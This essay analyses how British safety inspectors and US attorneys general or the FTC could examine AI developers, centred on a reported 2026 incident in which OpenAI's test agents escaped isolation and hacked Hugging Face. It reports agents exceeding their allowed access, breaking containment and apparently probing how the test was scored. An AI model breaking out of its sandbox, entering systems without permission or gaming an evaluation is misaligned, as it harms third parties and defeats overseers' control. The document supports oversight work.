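# Inspection powers and civil investigative demands as ways to examine AI developers

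## Two ways to examine a company, and what an AI developer holds

Governments have two main ways to find out what goes on inside a company. A safety inspector goes to the workplace, inspects and tests what is there, and questions the staff. An attorney general, the chief legal officer of a US state, usually works from a distance, sending the company a written order to produce documents and answer questions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, does much the same at the federal level, and its written order is called a civil investigative demand.

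Both methods developed around factories, shops and advertisers. In the second half of 2026, US officials began sending such orders to AI developers, the companies that train large AI models, over the safety of their testing. They were responding to an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. AI agents are programs in which a model carries out a task on computers step by step, largely without supervision. The incident is useful for comparing the two methods because most of the evidence about it is in OpenAI's own files.

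### Visiting and demanding

Section 20 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 is a good example of inspection powers. It lets inspectors enter premises at any reasonable time, or at any hour if they think the situation there may be dangerous. They need a reason to think the visit is necessary to enforce safety law, but they don't need evidence that anyone has broken it. They can therefore visit a factory with a spotless record, and may find a hazard such as a loose guard rail before anyone is hurt. Once inside, inspectors choose what to look at. They may tell staff to leave a room as it is, take photographs and samples, test equipment, remove items, and require people with relevant knowledge to answer questions.

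Attorneys general enforce particular laws, mainly consumer-protection laws, and usually investigate when they suspect that a company has broken one. When the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced its order to OpenAI, it said it wanted to find out whether the company had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The law can require less than suspicion. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the US Supreme Court accepted that an agency such as the FTC may investigate merely because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law. But investigators must still keep to the subject of the law they enforce. A consumer-protection lawyer can examine the safety of a company's testing only as part of asking whether the company misled or harmed the public, whereas a safety inspector can ask about the danger directly.

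Working from a distance also means that the company's own staff and lawyers search the files, decide what fits the request and send it in, often weeks later. But the investigator can ask for far more than one building contains. Alabama's order, *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), covers every relevant document that OpenAI controls, wherever the company keeps it and whoever wrote it. This is a considerable advantage when examining a business whose most important property is data in other people's buildings.

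### Subpoenas, demands, warrants and discovery

US lawyers distinguish four legal tools for obtaining evidence. An administrative subpoena is an order to produce documents or testimony that a public body issues without a judge, though the body generally has to ask a court to enforce the order if the company refuses. A civil investigative demand is an administrative subpoena that an agency issues before any lawsuit, and it can also require written answers and sworn testimony. A court warrant is a judge's permission to enter a particular place, search it and take particular things. Officers normally obtain one by swearing to facts showing that the search will probably turn up evidence of an offence. Discovery begins only after someone has sued. Each side can then make the other hand over relevant documents, answer written questions and testify, with a judge to settle disputes.

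In practice, officials and journalists use the names loosely. Alabama called its order a subpoena, though it also requires written answers, and journalists called the FTC's civil investigative demands subpoenas.

### The July 2026 intrusion

Hugging Face runs a platform on which developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents that ran on two of its most advanced models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, in an environment it believed was isolated from the internet. The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to the FBI and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July, according to the Associated Press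 article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, from IBTimes UK, reports California's claim that about 700 agents took part. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, arrived at the same figure in August, out of roughly 1,200 agents that were in contact with one another. Hugging Face's interim report counted more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. The agents also found four logins online and used them to enter four other services.

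### The demands that followed

Officials responded within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, at first with a request and then with orders:

- **3 August 2026.** Fifteen attorneys general, in a letter from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material. They warned that courts can punish a company for destroying evidence, but did not order OpenAI to hand anything over.
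- **24 August 2026.** Alabama, one of the fifteen, announced its subpoena.
- **29 or 30 September 2026.** California served an investigative subpoena. The state's announcement, the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), carries the date of 30 September and an update from the next day, and gives the day of service only as "yesterday".
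- **14 October 2026.** The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and to its competitor Anthropic, as Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported for the news site Axios. An FTC spokesperson confirmed them to CBS News for *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.
- **By 2 November 2026.** The Delaware Department of Justice served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, a year after it had approved the company's conversion to a for-profit structure, according to Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

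There may be others, since agencies need not announce such orders, and Curi reported that the FTC intended to send more of them to outside AI organisations. A subpoena from 12 June does not belong in the list because it came a month before the intrusion. In it, a coalition of 42 attorneys general led by New York's Letitia James demanded documents about ChatGPT's advertising, its handling of health data and its treatment of minors, as Tom's Hardware described in *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe*.

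California then sued OpenAI on 16 November. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state says its subpoenas had produced publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that describe some incidents in general terms. It also says OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of its agents during testing. The state therefore had a count of the incidents without the underlying records, and the count alone doesn't show which were trivial and which, if any, were as serious as the Hugging Face incident. IBTimes UK rightly notes that the company reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed them as 80 separate attacks.

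California makes its allegations on "information and belief", meaning that it thinks they are true but does not claim to know them first-hand. No court had ruled on them when the state filed. An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's Office and would continue to, and that the lawsuit singled OpenAI out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. The state may now obtain through discovery the files it did not get through its subpoenas.

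### Three kinds of material

An inspector at a chemical works can look at the tank that leaked, but one at an AI developer's head office would mostly find desks, laptops and meeting rooms. The developer trains and tests its models in data centres, many of which belong to cloud providers such as Microsoft or Amazon, so an investigator has to know which files to ask for and who has them.

Evaluation records are the documents and data from testing a model. Before the test, staff write a plan and a set of prompts or tasks. A settings file lists the model version, the tools it could use and the safeguards that were on. During the test, computers record a transcript of everything the model received and produced, including the commands it ran and their results, and keep separate logs of network connections and alarms. Spreadsheets of scores and a report follow, and the report usually goes through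 several drafts.

The settings would let an investigator check OpenAI's statement that it ran the July tests without the filters that stop its public models from pursuing high-risk hacking. The logs would show when the agents first made contact with the outside, when any alarm was raised, and how long a person took to react. The transcripts would help with the harder question of what the agents were trying to do. The fifteen attorneys general, who had only public reports to go on, wrote on 3 August that the intrusion was an attempt to steal an answer key and cheat on the test. Later that month, after examining the agents' behaviour and reasoning, METR judged that the attack seemed to aim mainly at finding out how the test's scoring worked. METR's reading deserves more weight because it rests on the agents' own traces. On that reading, hiding the answer key better would do little to stop such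 an attack.

The volume of these records makes them hard to examine. METR found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files with one another. The attorneys general quote a Reuters report citing four people who said that OpenAI's tests generate so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. An investigator who receives all of it may learn little from it. But the developer is seldom the only one with records. Outside evaluators keep their own notes and results, and Hugging Face published a technical timeline of the attack that an investigator could compare with OpenAI's logs.

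Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, stored in very large files. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights, or about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A developer holds many sets of weights, because it saves copies at intervals during training and then adapts the finished model for different uses. The files sit in the data centres where the company trains and runs its models, and if the company has not published a model, there may be no copy anywhere else.

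An investigator would learn almost nothing from reading the weights but can learn a good deal from running them. With suitable hardware and software, an investigator could repeat a test, switch the filters on or change the instructions, and see whether the model still behaves as it did. Comparing the files could also settle whether the model a company tested is the one it later sold. But whoever holds the weights can run the model for any purpose, and a copy of the unreleased July model in a state office would be a hacking tool held by people with no experience in guarding one. Alabama asked for all materials relating to that model, which, read literally, might include its weights. Its lawyers were probably thinking of documents, since the request's format instructions call for letter-size page images.

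Internal safety discussions are the messages, minutes, memos and staff recollections that show what a company knew about a risk and why it acted as it did. Examples include a chat thread in which an engineer reports that an agent has done something odd, the ticket she opens about it, the minutes of the meeting where the company decides to carry on, and margin comments on a draft safety report. The firms that supply the company's chat and email software store much of this material, and some of it is on employees' phones. When lawyers take part in these discussions, the company may be able to withhold them under legal privilege, the right to keep certain communications with lawyers confidential.

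Logs can show that an alarm went off, but they seldom show whether anyone read it, worried about it and was overruled. California accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and blames an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Both claims are about what people knew and wanted, and the state will have trouble proving either from transcripts and scores.

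Some of the evidence exists only in people's memories, and those people change jobs. An inspector can question whoever is present during a visit, but an attorney general first has to find out whom to ask. Alabama therefore told OpenAI to identify every employee, officer and agent who had raised a concern about the safety or security of its model testing.

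## Which investigators have authority over AI development

Alabama could require OpenAI to name the employees who had raised concerns because the state was enforcing a consumer-protection law, and those employees' evidence might show whether the company had broken it. Every investigator is similarly limited to requests relevant to the laws it enforces, and a company can object to a request that goes beyond them. Most of these laws are older than the AI industry, so an investigator first has to show that they cover a company's failure to contain a model it is testing.

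### British safety law

British inspectors may use the powers in section 20 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 only "for the purpose of carrying into effect any of the relevant statutory provisions". These provisions are the safety duties in the Act, the regulations that ministers make under it and some older safety laws. The limit appears throughout the section, including in the power to enter premises. Inspectors may also demand documents that safety law doesn't require a company to keep, but only if they need them for an examination with the same purpose. An inspector who wants an AI developer's test logs must therefore identify a safety duty that the logs bear on, and a concern about copyright or misleading advertisements isn't enough.

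The section also limits inspectors to matters for which their appointing authority is responsible. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's national safety regulator, shares inspections with local councils, which generally cover offices. An inspector at a developer's London office would probably come from the council, unless the council had agreed to transfer responsibility for the premises to the HSE.

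Section 2 of the UK's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect the health, safety and welfare of their own staff "so far as is reasonably practicable". They must take a precaution unless its cost and trouble would be grossly out of proportion to the risk, and in a prosecution the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. At an AI developer, section 2 covers the safety of data centre electricians on its staff and the mental health of employees who read disturbing outputs all day. It has little to do with a model's effects on people outside the company.

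Section 6 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 applies to companies that design, make, import or supply articles for use at work. They must make the article safe for the workers who use it, carry out the necessary tests and tell customers how to use it safely. A robot arm with an AI controller is clearly such an article. A model that customers use over the internet may not be, because the Act defines an article as plant or a component of plant, and plant as machinery, equipment or an appliance. An inspector could argue that software is a component of the machine that runs it, but the Act was written with physical machinery in mind.

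Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 is more promising. It requires every employer to conduct its undertaking, meaning its business or activity, so that people it doesn't employ aren't exposed to risks to their health or safety, so far as is reasonably practicable. Under section 1(3), these include risks from the way a company runs its undertaking and from the plant it uses. Testing models is central to an AI developer's business, so a risk from a test would very probably arise from the conduct of its undertaking. That might be true even if an outside firm ran the test. In *R v Associated Octel* (1996), the House of Lords upheld a chemical company's conviction after a fire injured a contractor's employee who was repairing a tank at its site, because the repair was part of the company's own undertaking.

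A model's outputs are harder to classify. If a chatbot running on the developer's own computers tells a user to mix two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas, the developer is arguably exposing the user to a risk through its own activity. If the developer has published the weights and a stranger runs the model at home, the developer can argue that the undertaking is no longer its own.

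An inspector relying on section 3 doesn't need to find anyone who was harmed. *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993) concerned the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, which inspectors had linked to the museum's cooling towers in London. The museum argued that the prosecution had to show an actual danger to the public. The Court of Appeal disagreed and read "risk" as the possibility of danger, so the prosecution did not have to prove that bacteria had escaped into the air or that a passer-by could have inhaled them. By the same reasoning, an inspector could act on a badly isolated AI test environment before anything got out. The risk must still be real, and the House of Lords said in *R v Chargot* (2008) that the law does not concern itself with trivial or fanciful risks.

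The words "health or safety" are a bigger obstacle. In July, the agents broke into a company's servers, which threatened data and property. An inspector would have to argue that agents able to do this could also have got into a hospital's systems, and that the developer should have guarded against it. The intrusion makes that argument much more plausible, but no British court appears to have considered it. The Act also covers only work in Great Britain and, through later orders, certain activities offshore, so a test that a company runs from California is probably outside it even if the victim is in Britain.

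The HSE describes its role more narrowly than section 3 might allow. In a statement on its approach to AI, first published in 2024, it says it regulates AI where its use affects health and safety, and expects companies to assess and control the risks, including those from cyberattacks. The statement is mainly guidance for businesses that use AI, such as a warehouse with driverless trucks. The HSE has not presented itself as the supervisor of companies that train models.

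No other British regulator has that job either. The AI Security Institute, a government body, can test advanced models only if their developers agree. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced bills in 2023 and 2025 to create an AI Authority, but neither became law. The Authority would mainly have coordinated existing regulators, although the bills would also have required AI businesses to give accredited auditors access to their systems. Ministers have talked since 2024 of legislating for the most powerful models but have not introduced a bill to create an AI regulator.

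### US consumer protection

The FTC and the state attorneys general rely on consumer protection laws. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Most states have a similar statute, such as Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

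These laws don't mention AI, which makes them easy to apply to it. Investigators can compare a developer's published safety assurances with what it did. If a company told customers that it tested dangerous models in secure isolation while its engineers knew that the isolation was poor, a lawyer could treat that as an ordinary case of deception. The FTC seems to be collecting evidence of this kind, since its demands cover marketing materials as well as safety incidents, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

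The FTC can bring an unfairness case without showing that a company made a false statement. It has done so since 2005 against companies that stored customers' data carelessly, and in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015) a federal appeals court accepted that poor cybersecurity can be an unfair practice. A developer that lets its agents enter other people's systems without permission could be similarly careless.

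Officials frame their demands as consumer protection because no federal law lets them investigate dangerous AI itself. President Trump has resisted new regulation and pointed to existing law enforcement instead. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that a senior FTC official told Reuters the agency was looking into the dangers AI poses to consumers. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has said that he avoids "anthropomorphizing" AI tools, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. In his view, a company can't blame the tool for doing what someone told it to do. The FTC has asked about AI development before, in a 20-page letter it sent OpenAI in 2023 that also covered security practices and the handling of personal data.

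But consumer law is poorly suited to a failure inside a laboratory. Other state cases against OpenAI concern matters such as health data, overly flattering chatbots and marketing to children and old people, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*. In such cases, the state can point to customers who used a product or saw an advertisement. In July nobody had bought the unreleased model, and the main victim was another company, which had not relied on OpenAI's promises to its customers.

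Alabama described the problem broadly to bring it under consumer law. According to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state is asking whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products" broke consumer law and poses a continuing risk to Alabamians. But an experimental model isn't obviously a product, and a continuing risk is harder to prove than a loss that has already happened. In its subpoena, the state also asks OpenAI to work out all the damage the hack caused, which would help if the state had to show injury in court. The awkward fit with consumer law matters less during an investigation than it would at a trial.

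California's November lawsuit instead treats OpenAI's conduct as a public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that harms the health, comfort or property of a whole community. The state can bring such a claim without finding a customer or a false promise. The California Department of Justice cited no statute when it announced its subpoena. Attorney General Rob Bonta said only that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to prevent cyberattacks, including "during model testing and development".

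### State laws on advanced AI

California also has a law written for AI developers, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally, and report critical safety incidents to it, normally within 15 days. Only the attorney general can sue over violations, for up to $1 million each.

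California's SB 53 gives the attorney general new rules to enforce, but no inspectors or right of entry. To investigate, the office relies on its general power under the state's Government Code to subpoena evidence on matters within its responsibility.

The July intrusion may not count as a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also qualifies, but the law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The definition of an incident also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A lawyer might argue that the July agents fit that last category. Evidence that OpenAI broke its own published framework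 would be a better basis for a case, because the state could then sue however little damage followed.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to apply to the events of July. The power to investigate also comes mainly from older law. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general subpoena records and witnesses when investigating repeated fraud or illegality.

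Some states have moved closer to regulating development itself. Illinois legislation lists development among the activities it regulates, according to Zhang Ying's Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (Huxiu, 2026). Zhang adds that the main disclosure duties in the state laws still begin when a company deploys a model.

The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and later that year supporters failed to add one to the annual defence bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so these laws stay in force unless Congress or a court displaces them. When the California Department of Justice announced its subpoena to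 OpenAI, it counted three federal attempts to override state AI laws. It later sued the company.

Consumer-protection statutes are less exposed to federal attempts to preempt state AI laws. The 2025 moratorium would have exempted general laws that treat AI like any other business. An attorney general who relies on an old deceptive-practices statute therefore faces less risk of preemption than one who relies on SB 53, even though SB 53 is better suited to AI development.

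### The EU AI Act and models under test

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the duties that the EU's AI Act places on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. Lawyers disagree about whether these duties apply while a company is still testing a model.

People who think the AI Office's powers don't cover models before they are placed on the market can point to the EU AI Act's definitions. As Zhang explains, the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before then. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules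 Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the Act "product legislation" and says there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that the current rules don't cover research and testing, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*.

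The Commission disagrees, but its officials have given different reasons. It told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. According to The New Indian Express, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. An unnamed official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

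If the duties begin with training, the AI Office can ask how a company isolates its tests before anything goes wrong, but if they begin with an escape, it has to wait for one. The Act gives some support to starting with training, because a developer must notify the Commission when it knows that a model will cross the computing threshold for systemic risk, which can happen well before release. Support for starting with an escape is harder to find in the text. Article 2(8) does withhold the exemption from "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI did not plan to test its agents on Hugging Face.

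The Commission seems to take the broad view. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a report required by the Act after a May incident in which models escaped testing and interacted with RubyGems, an online software library. OpenAI could only have owed that report if the Act covered an incident during testing.

The outcome may depend more on the facts of a case than on the general argument. A company that uses a new model for its own daily work has a weaker claim to the exemption than one that is only testing it. Eliška Andrš argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) that companies cannot assume a model they never release is outside the Act. The July agents ran on two models, and only one was unreleased. If OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU, the pre-market exemption would not protect its tests of that model. The Commission's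 case is weakest for the unreleased model, which reached the outside world only by accident. The EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

In October the AI Office tested its authority by sending requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient. Whichever account of the Act is right, the office had already asked about testing in its first round of requests to leading developers, which included a question about whether they run models in environments the models can't break out of.

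### Who could have opened a file on 21 July 2026

The investigators who might have acted on the day of OpenAI's announcement stood as follows.

| Investigator | Could it open a formal file that day? | Legal ground | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Yes | Section 5 of the FTC Act | Showing deception or injury to consumers |
| Alabama and other states | Yes | Deceptive-practices laws | The victim was a company, and the test was not a sale |
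| California | Yes | Consumer law, public nuisance and SB 53 | SB 53 defines incidents narrowly |
| New York | Yes, but not under RAISE | General fraud and consumer laws | RAISE was not yet in force |
| FBI | Yes | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Proving that a person intended the break-in |
| European Commission | No | AI Act | Its enforcement powers began on 2 August |
| HSE or a local council | Only if the company ran the test in Britain | Section 3 of the 1974 Act | Showing a risk to health or safety |

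The FTC was the best placed of the civil investigators. According to an unnamed source in The Indian Express, it had taken early steps in its inquiry before the July disclosure, so it could add the intrusion to that work. The FBI had Hugging Face's own report of the attack. Unlike civil investigators, criminal prosecutors would have to prove that a person intended the access, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional access.

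The Commission had the most relevant law but could not yet enforce it. Its officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before the public heard (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Until 2 August, however, the AI Office could only engage with companies informally (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Digital SME Alliance, a lobby group for small technology firms, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Because the duties themselves had applied since August 2025, the Commission could ask from 2 August whether OpenAI had been meeting them in July.

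A British inspector would have had the weakest claim to authority that day, since nothing suggests that OpenAI ran the tests in Britain. If it had run them in London, an inspector could have opened a case in June. Under the *Science Museum* judgment, the inspector could have acted on poor isolation alone, provided that it put somebody's health or safety at risk.

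## Entering premises and examining what is there

An inspector with such a case would start by visiting the company's office. Section 20(2) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* lists thirteen powers, lettered (a) to (m), and eight of them govern the visit. Parliament wrote them for factories and building sites. They suit an AI company's office fairly well, but less well when the company's computers are somewhere else.

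### A visit to an AI company's office

Paragraph (a) gives the power of entry, and the section requires neither notice nor a judge's permission. Office hours are plainly a reasonable time, and a company that runs tests overnight with staff on call would struggle to object to an evening visit, even if the inspector saw no danger that would justify entry at any hour. The paragraph covers "any premises", so it might extend to a spare room from which an engineer supervises tests, though an inspector would want a strong reason before entering someone's home. It gives no express power to break down a door, but refusing entry is an offence.

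Inspectors carry a document they call a warrant, which only proves their appointment. The HSE's booklet on these warrants (2022) covers the 1974 Act and laws on pesticides, animal pathogens, electricity supply and fire safety, but it names no law about software.

Paragraph (b) lets the inspector bring a police officer, but only with reasonable cause to expect serious obstruction. A receptionist who wants every visitor to sign a confidentiality agreement hardly meets that test. Paragraph (c) will matter more at an AI company. It lets the inspector bring equipment and anyone else the enforcing authority has authorised. A council inspector, who would probably handle a London office, is unlikely to know whether a test environment is properly sealed. The council could authorise a network engineer, or a tester from the AI Security Institute if the institute agreed to lend one. The specialist can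 suggest what to ask for, but the inspector holds the powers and has to give any orders.

Paragraph (d) allows whatever examination and investigation is necessary to enforce safety law. At a developer's office, the inspector could begin with the tests then running. The engineer on duty could bring up a list of them, the tools each agent has, the rules on which outside addresses the test machines can contact, and the past week's alarms. The inspector might then ask what happens when an alarm goes off at three in the morning, including who is called. If nobody in the room knows, the inspector has learnt something that probably would not have been apparent from the written procedures.

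Under paragraph (f), the inspector may take measurements, photographs and recordings. In an AI company's office, that could mean filming a screen while an engineer opens the network settings, or timing how long staff take to stop a running agent. Paragraph (f) gives the inspector more freedom than (d), because it covers whatever the inspector "considers necessary" for the examination. But the inspector probably can't use it to avoid the rules on documents, because photographing page after page of a log is copying a document, which section 20 deals with separately.

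The next five powers concern particular kinds of evidence:

- **(g)** Take samples of articles, substances and the air.
- **(h)** Dismantle or test an article or substance that appears dangerous.
- **(i)** Take possession of such an article or substance and keep it.
- **(j)** Require people to answer questions.
- **(k)** Require documents, inspect them and copy them.

### Logins and demonstrations

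An inspector can't examine a locked computer without help. Paragraph (l) lets the inspector require any person to provide "facilities and assistance" with things that the person controls or is responsible for, if the inspector needs that help to use one of the other powers.

A live demonstration fits these conditions well. An inspector can ask an operator to start a press to see whether the guard comes down. Asking an engineer to try to open an outside website from inside the test environment is a similar request and takes about a minute. Repeating a full hacking test would fit less well, because it could create the danger the inspector came to look for. An inspector who wanted to run a test personally would need to rely on the power in paragraph (h), which has its own conditions.

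A login is harder to justify. The company's system administrator controls the accounts, so the first condition is easy to meet, but the company can argue that the inspector doesn't need a login if an engineer will open whatever the inspector names. The inspector could reply that an engineer doing the searching would control what the inspector sees, and that nobody can ask for a folder without knowing it exists. A temporary read-only account would largely satisfy both sides, and a court would probably accept it as necessary assistance. An account that kept working for months would turn a visit into ongoing monitoring, which section 20 doesn't clearly provide for. No British court seems to have ruled on either kind of account.

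Paragraph (m) adds "any other power which is necessary" for enforcing safety law. Courts usually interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, so they would be unlikely to let an inspector use (m) to avoid the conditions attached to seizing articles or demanding documents. Paragraph (m) could support a modest practical order, such as telling the company to suspend the automatic deletion of its logs.

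### Freezing a system that runs on rented servers

Paragraph (e) lets the inspector direct that premises, or anything in them, be left undisturbed for as long as the examination reasonably requires. After a factory accident, for example, staff can comply by keeping away from the machine. The inspector can give this binding order on the spot, whereas the fifteen attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August could only ask the company to preserve its records.

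A test environment in the cloud can be lost even if nobody touches it. It usually consists of virtual machines, which are simulated computers that the company creates on a provider's hardware for one test and deletes afterwards. Software may delete these machines on schedule and overwrite logs that reach a certain age. To preserve the environment, someone has to switch off the deletion and save a snapshot, a copy of each machine's disks and sometimes its memory. If an agent is still running, staff should pause it first. Shutting the machine down would erase whatever was only in its memory, and leaving the agent running might let it continue an attack.

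Paragraph (e) is also legally limited to premises that the inspector has power to enter and things inside them. In an inspection of the London office, that includes an engineer's laptop but not a virtual machine on a server in Slough. The inspector could go to the Slough data centre, which is also premises, and give the direction to the cloud provider. But one physical server may do work for several customers, so an order to leave it untouched could disrupt businesses that have nothing to do with the test. It would be simpler to require the AI company's staff, under paragraph (l), to pause the agents and save the snapshot from their desks.

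The cloud provider may not be much help, because its technicians can point to a rack of machines but often can't read what a customer has encrypted on them. Subsection (9), which took effect in 2020, also prevents inspectors from using section 20 to obtain communications data from a telecommunications operator without the operator's consent. Communications data means roughly who contacted whom, when and from where, and excludes the content of messages. The legal definition of an operator is broad enough that it might include a cloud provider, and someone investigating an escaped agent would want the provider's records of which machine contacted which address.

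### Data held abroad

The difficulty grows when the server is in another country. An inspector in London may be looking at a log stored in Virginia. Parliament has dealt with this more directly for the police. Under section 19 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, an officer lawfully on premises can, in certain circumstances, require that electronic information "accessible from the premises" be produced in a form the officer can take away. The inspector's powers in section 20 contain no such words, so an inspector has to rely on the general powers to examine, require documents and demand assistance.

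The leading British case on documents abroad is the UK Supreme Court's *R (KBR, Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021). The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates complex fraud, can order people to produce documents under section 2(3) of the Criminal Justice Act 1987. In April 2017 it sent such an order to KBR's British subsidiary, which handed over some documents and said that its parent company held any others. That July, officers of the parent came to London for a meeting, and the SFO handed one of them a second order, addressed to the parent itself, KBR, Inc, a US company that had never carried on business in Britain.

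A lower court upheld the second order because the parent had a sufficient connection with Britain. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. British courts presume that Parliament doesn't intend its laws to apply abroad, partly out of respect for other states, and section 2(3) had no express words extending it abroad. The SFO argued that it couldn't investigate international fraud properly without a power that reached foreign companies. The judges replied that Parliament had planned for foreign evidence to come through cooperation between governments, with safeguards on how investigators use documents and when they return them. They thought it unlikely that Parliament had meant the SFO to bypass those safeguards by threatening foreign companies with prosecution. They also rejected the lower court's "sufficient connection" test because it rewrote the statute.

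The presumption also applies to section 20, and the argument for overcoming it is weaker there because the inspector's powers begin with entry to premises, whereas the SFO had a standalone power to demand documents. An inspector who handed a document order to a visiting executive of a US developer would very probably fail as the SFO did, even if the executive was in the company's London office.

The Supreme Court accepted that the SFO could compel a British company to produce documents it holds abroad, but said that this had no bearing on the case of a foreign company. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* discusses the lower court's example of a British company that keeps its documents on a foreign server. By the same reasoning, a developer incorporated in Britain couldn't keep its records from an inspector merely by renting servers in Ireland. The Supreme Court also warned against carrying conclusions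 from one statute to another, but it would be odd if a safety inspector could see less of a British company's records because of its choice of hosting provider.

The most likely arrangement falls between these cases. A US developer has a London subsidiary, whose engineers can open the parent's test records from their desks. The inspector could argue that opening a file in London is assistance with something within the engineer's control, and that nobody in America has to do anything. The parent could reply that the records are its own, and that the inspector is using an employee to get what the SFO couldn't get through an executive. The inspector has the better argument for files the engineer already uses at work, at least when the inspector only wants to see them. The argument is weaker if the inspector wants to take copies away, and it fails if someone in San Francisco would have to give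 the engineer access. A parent that expected a visit could therefore limit what an inspector sees by restricting the London staff's permissions beforehand.

### The American power and the need for a warrant

The US counterpart of section 20 is section 8(a) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. It authorises inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to enter any workplace "without delay and at reasonable times", inspect its machines, equipment and materials, and question employers and employees in private. The Act also punishes people who give a company advance warning of an inspection. It protects fewer people than the British Act, because an employer's general duty is to keep its own employees free from hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA could therefore examine the wiring in a developer's data centre, but it would have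 little ground to examine a model that endangers people outside the company.

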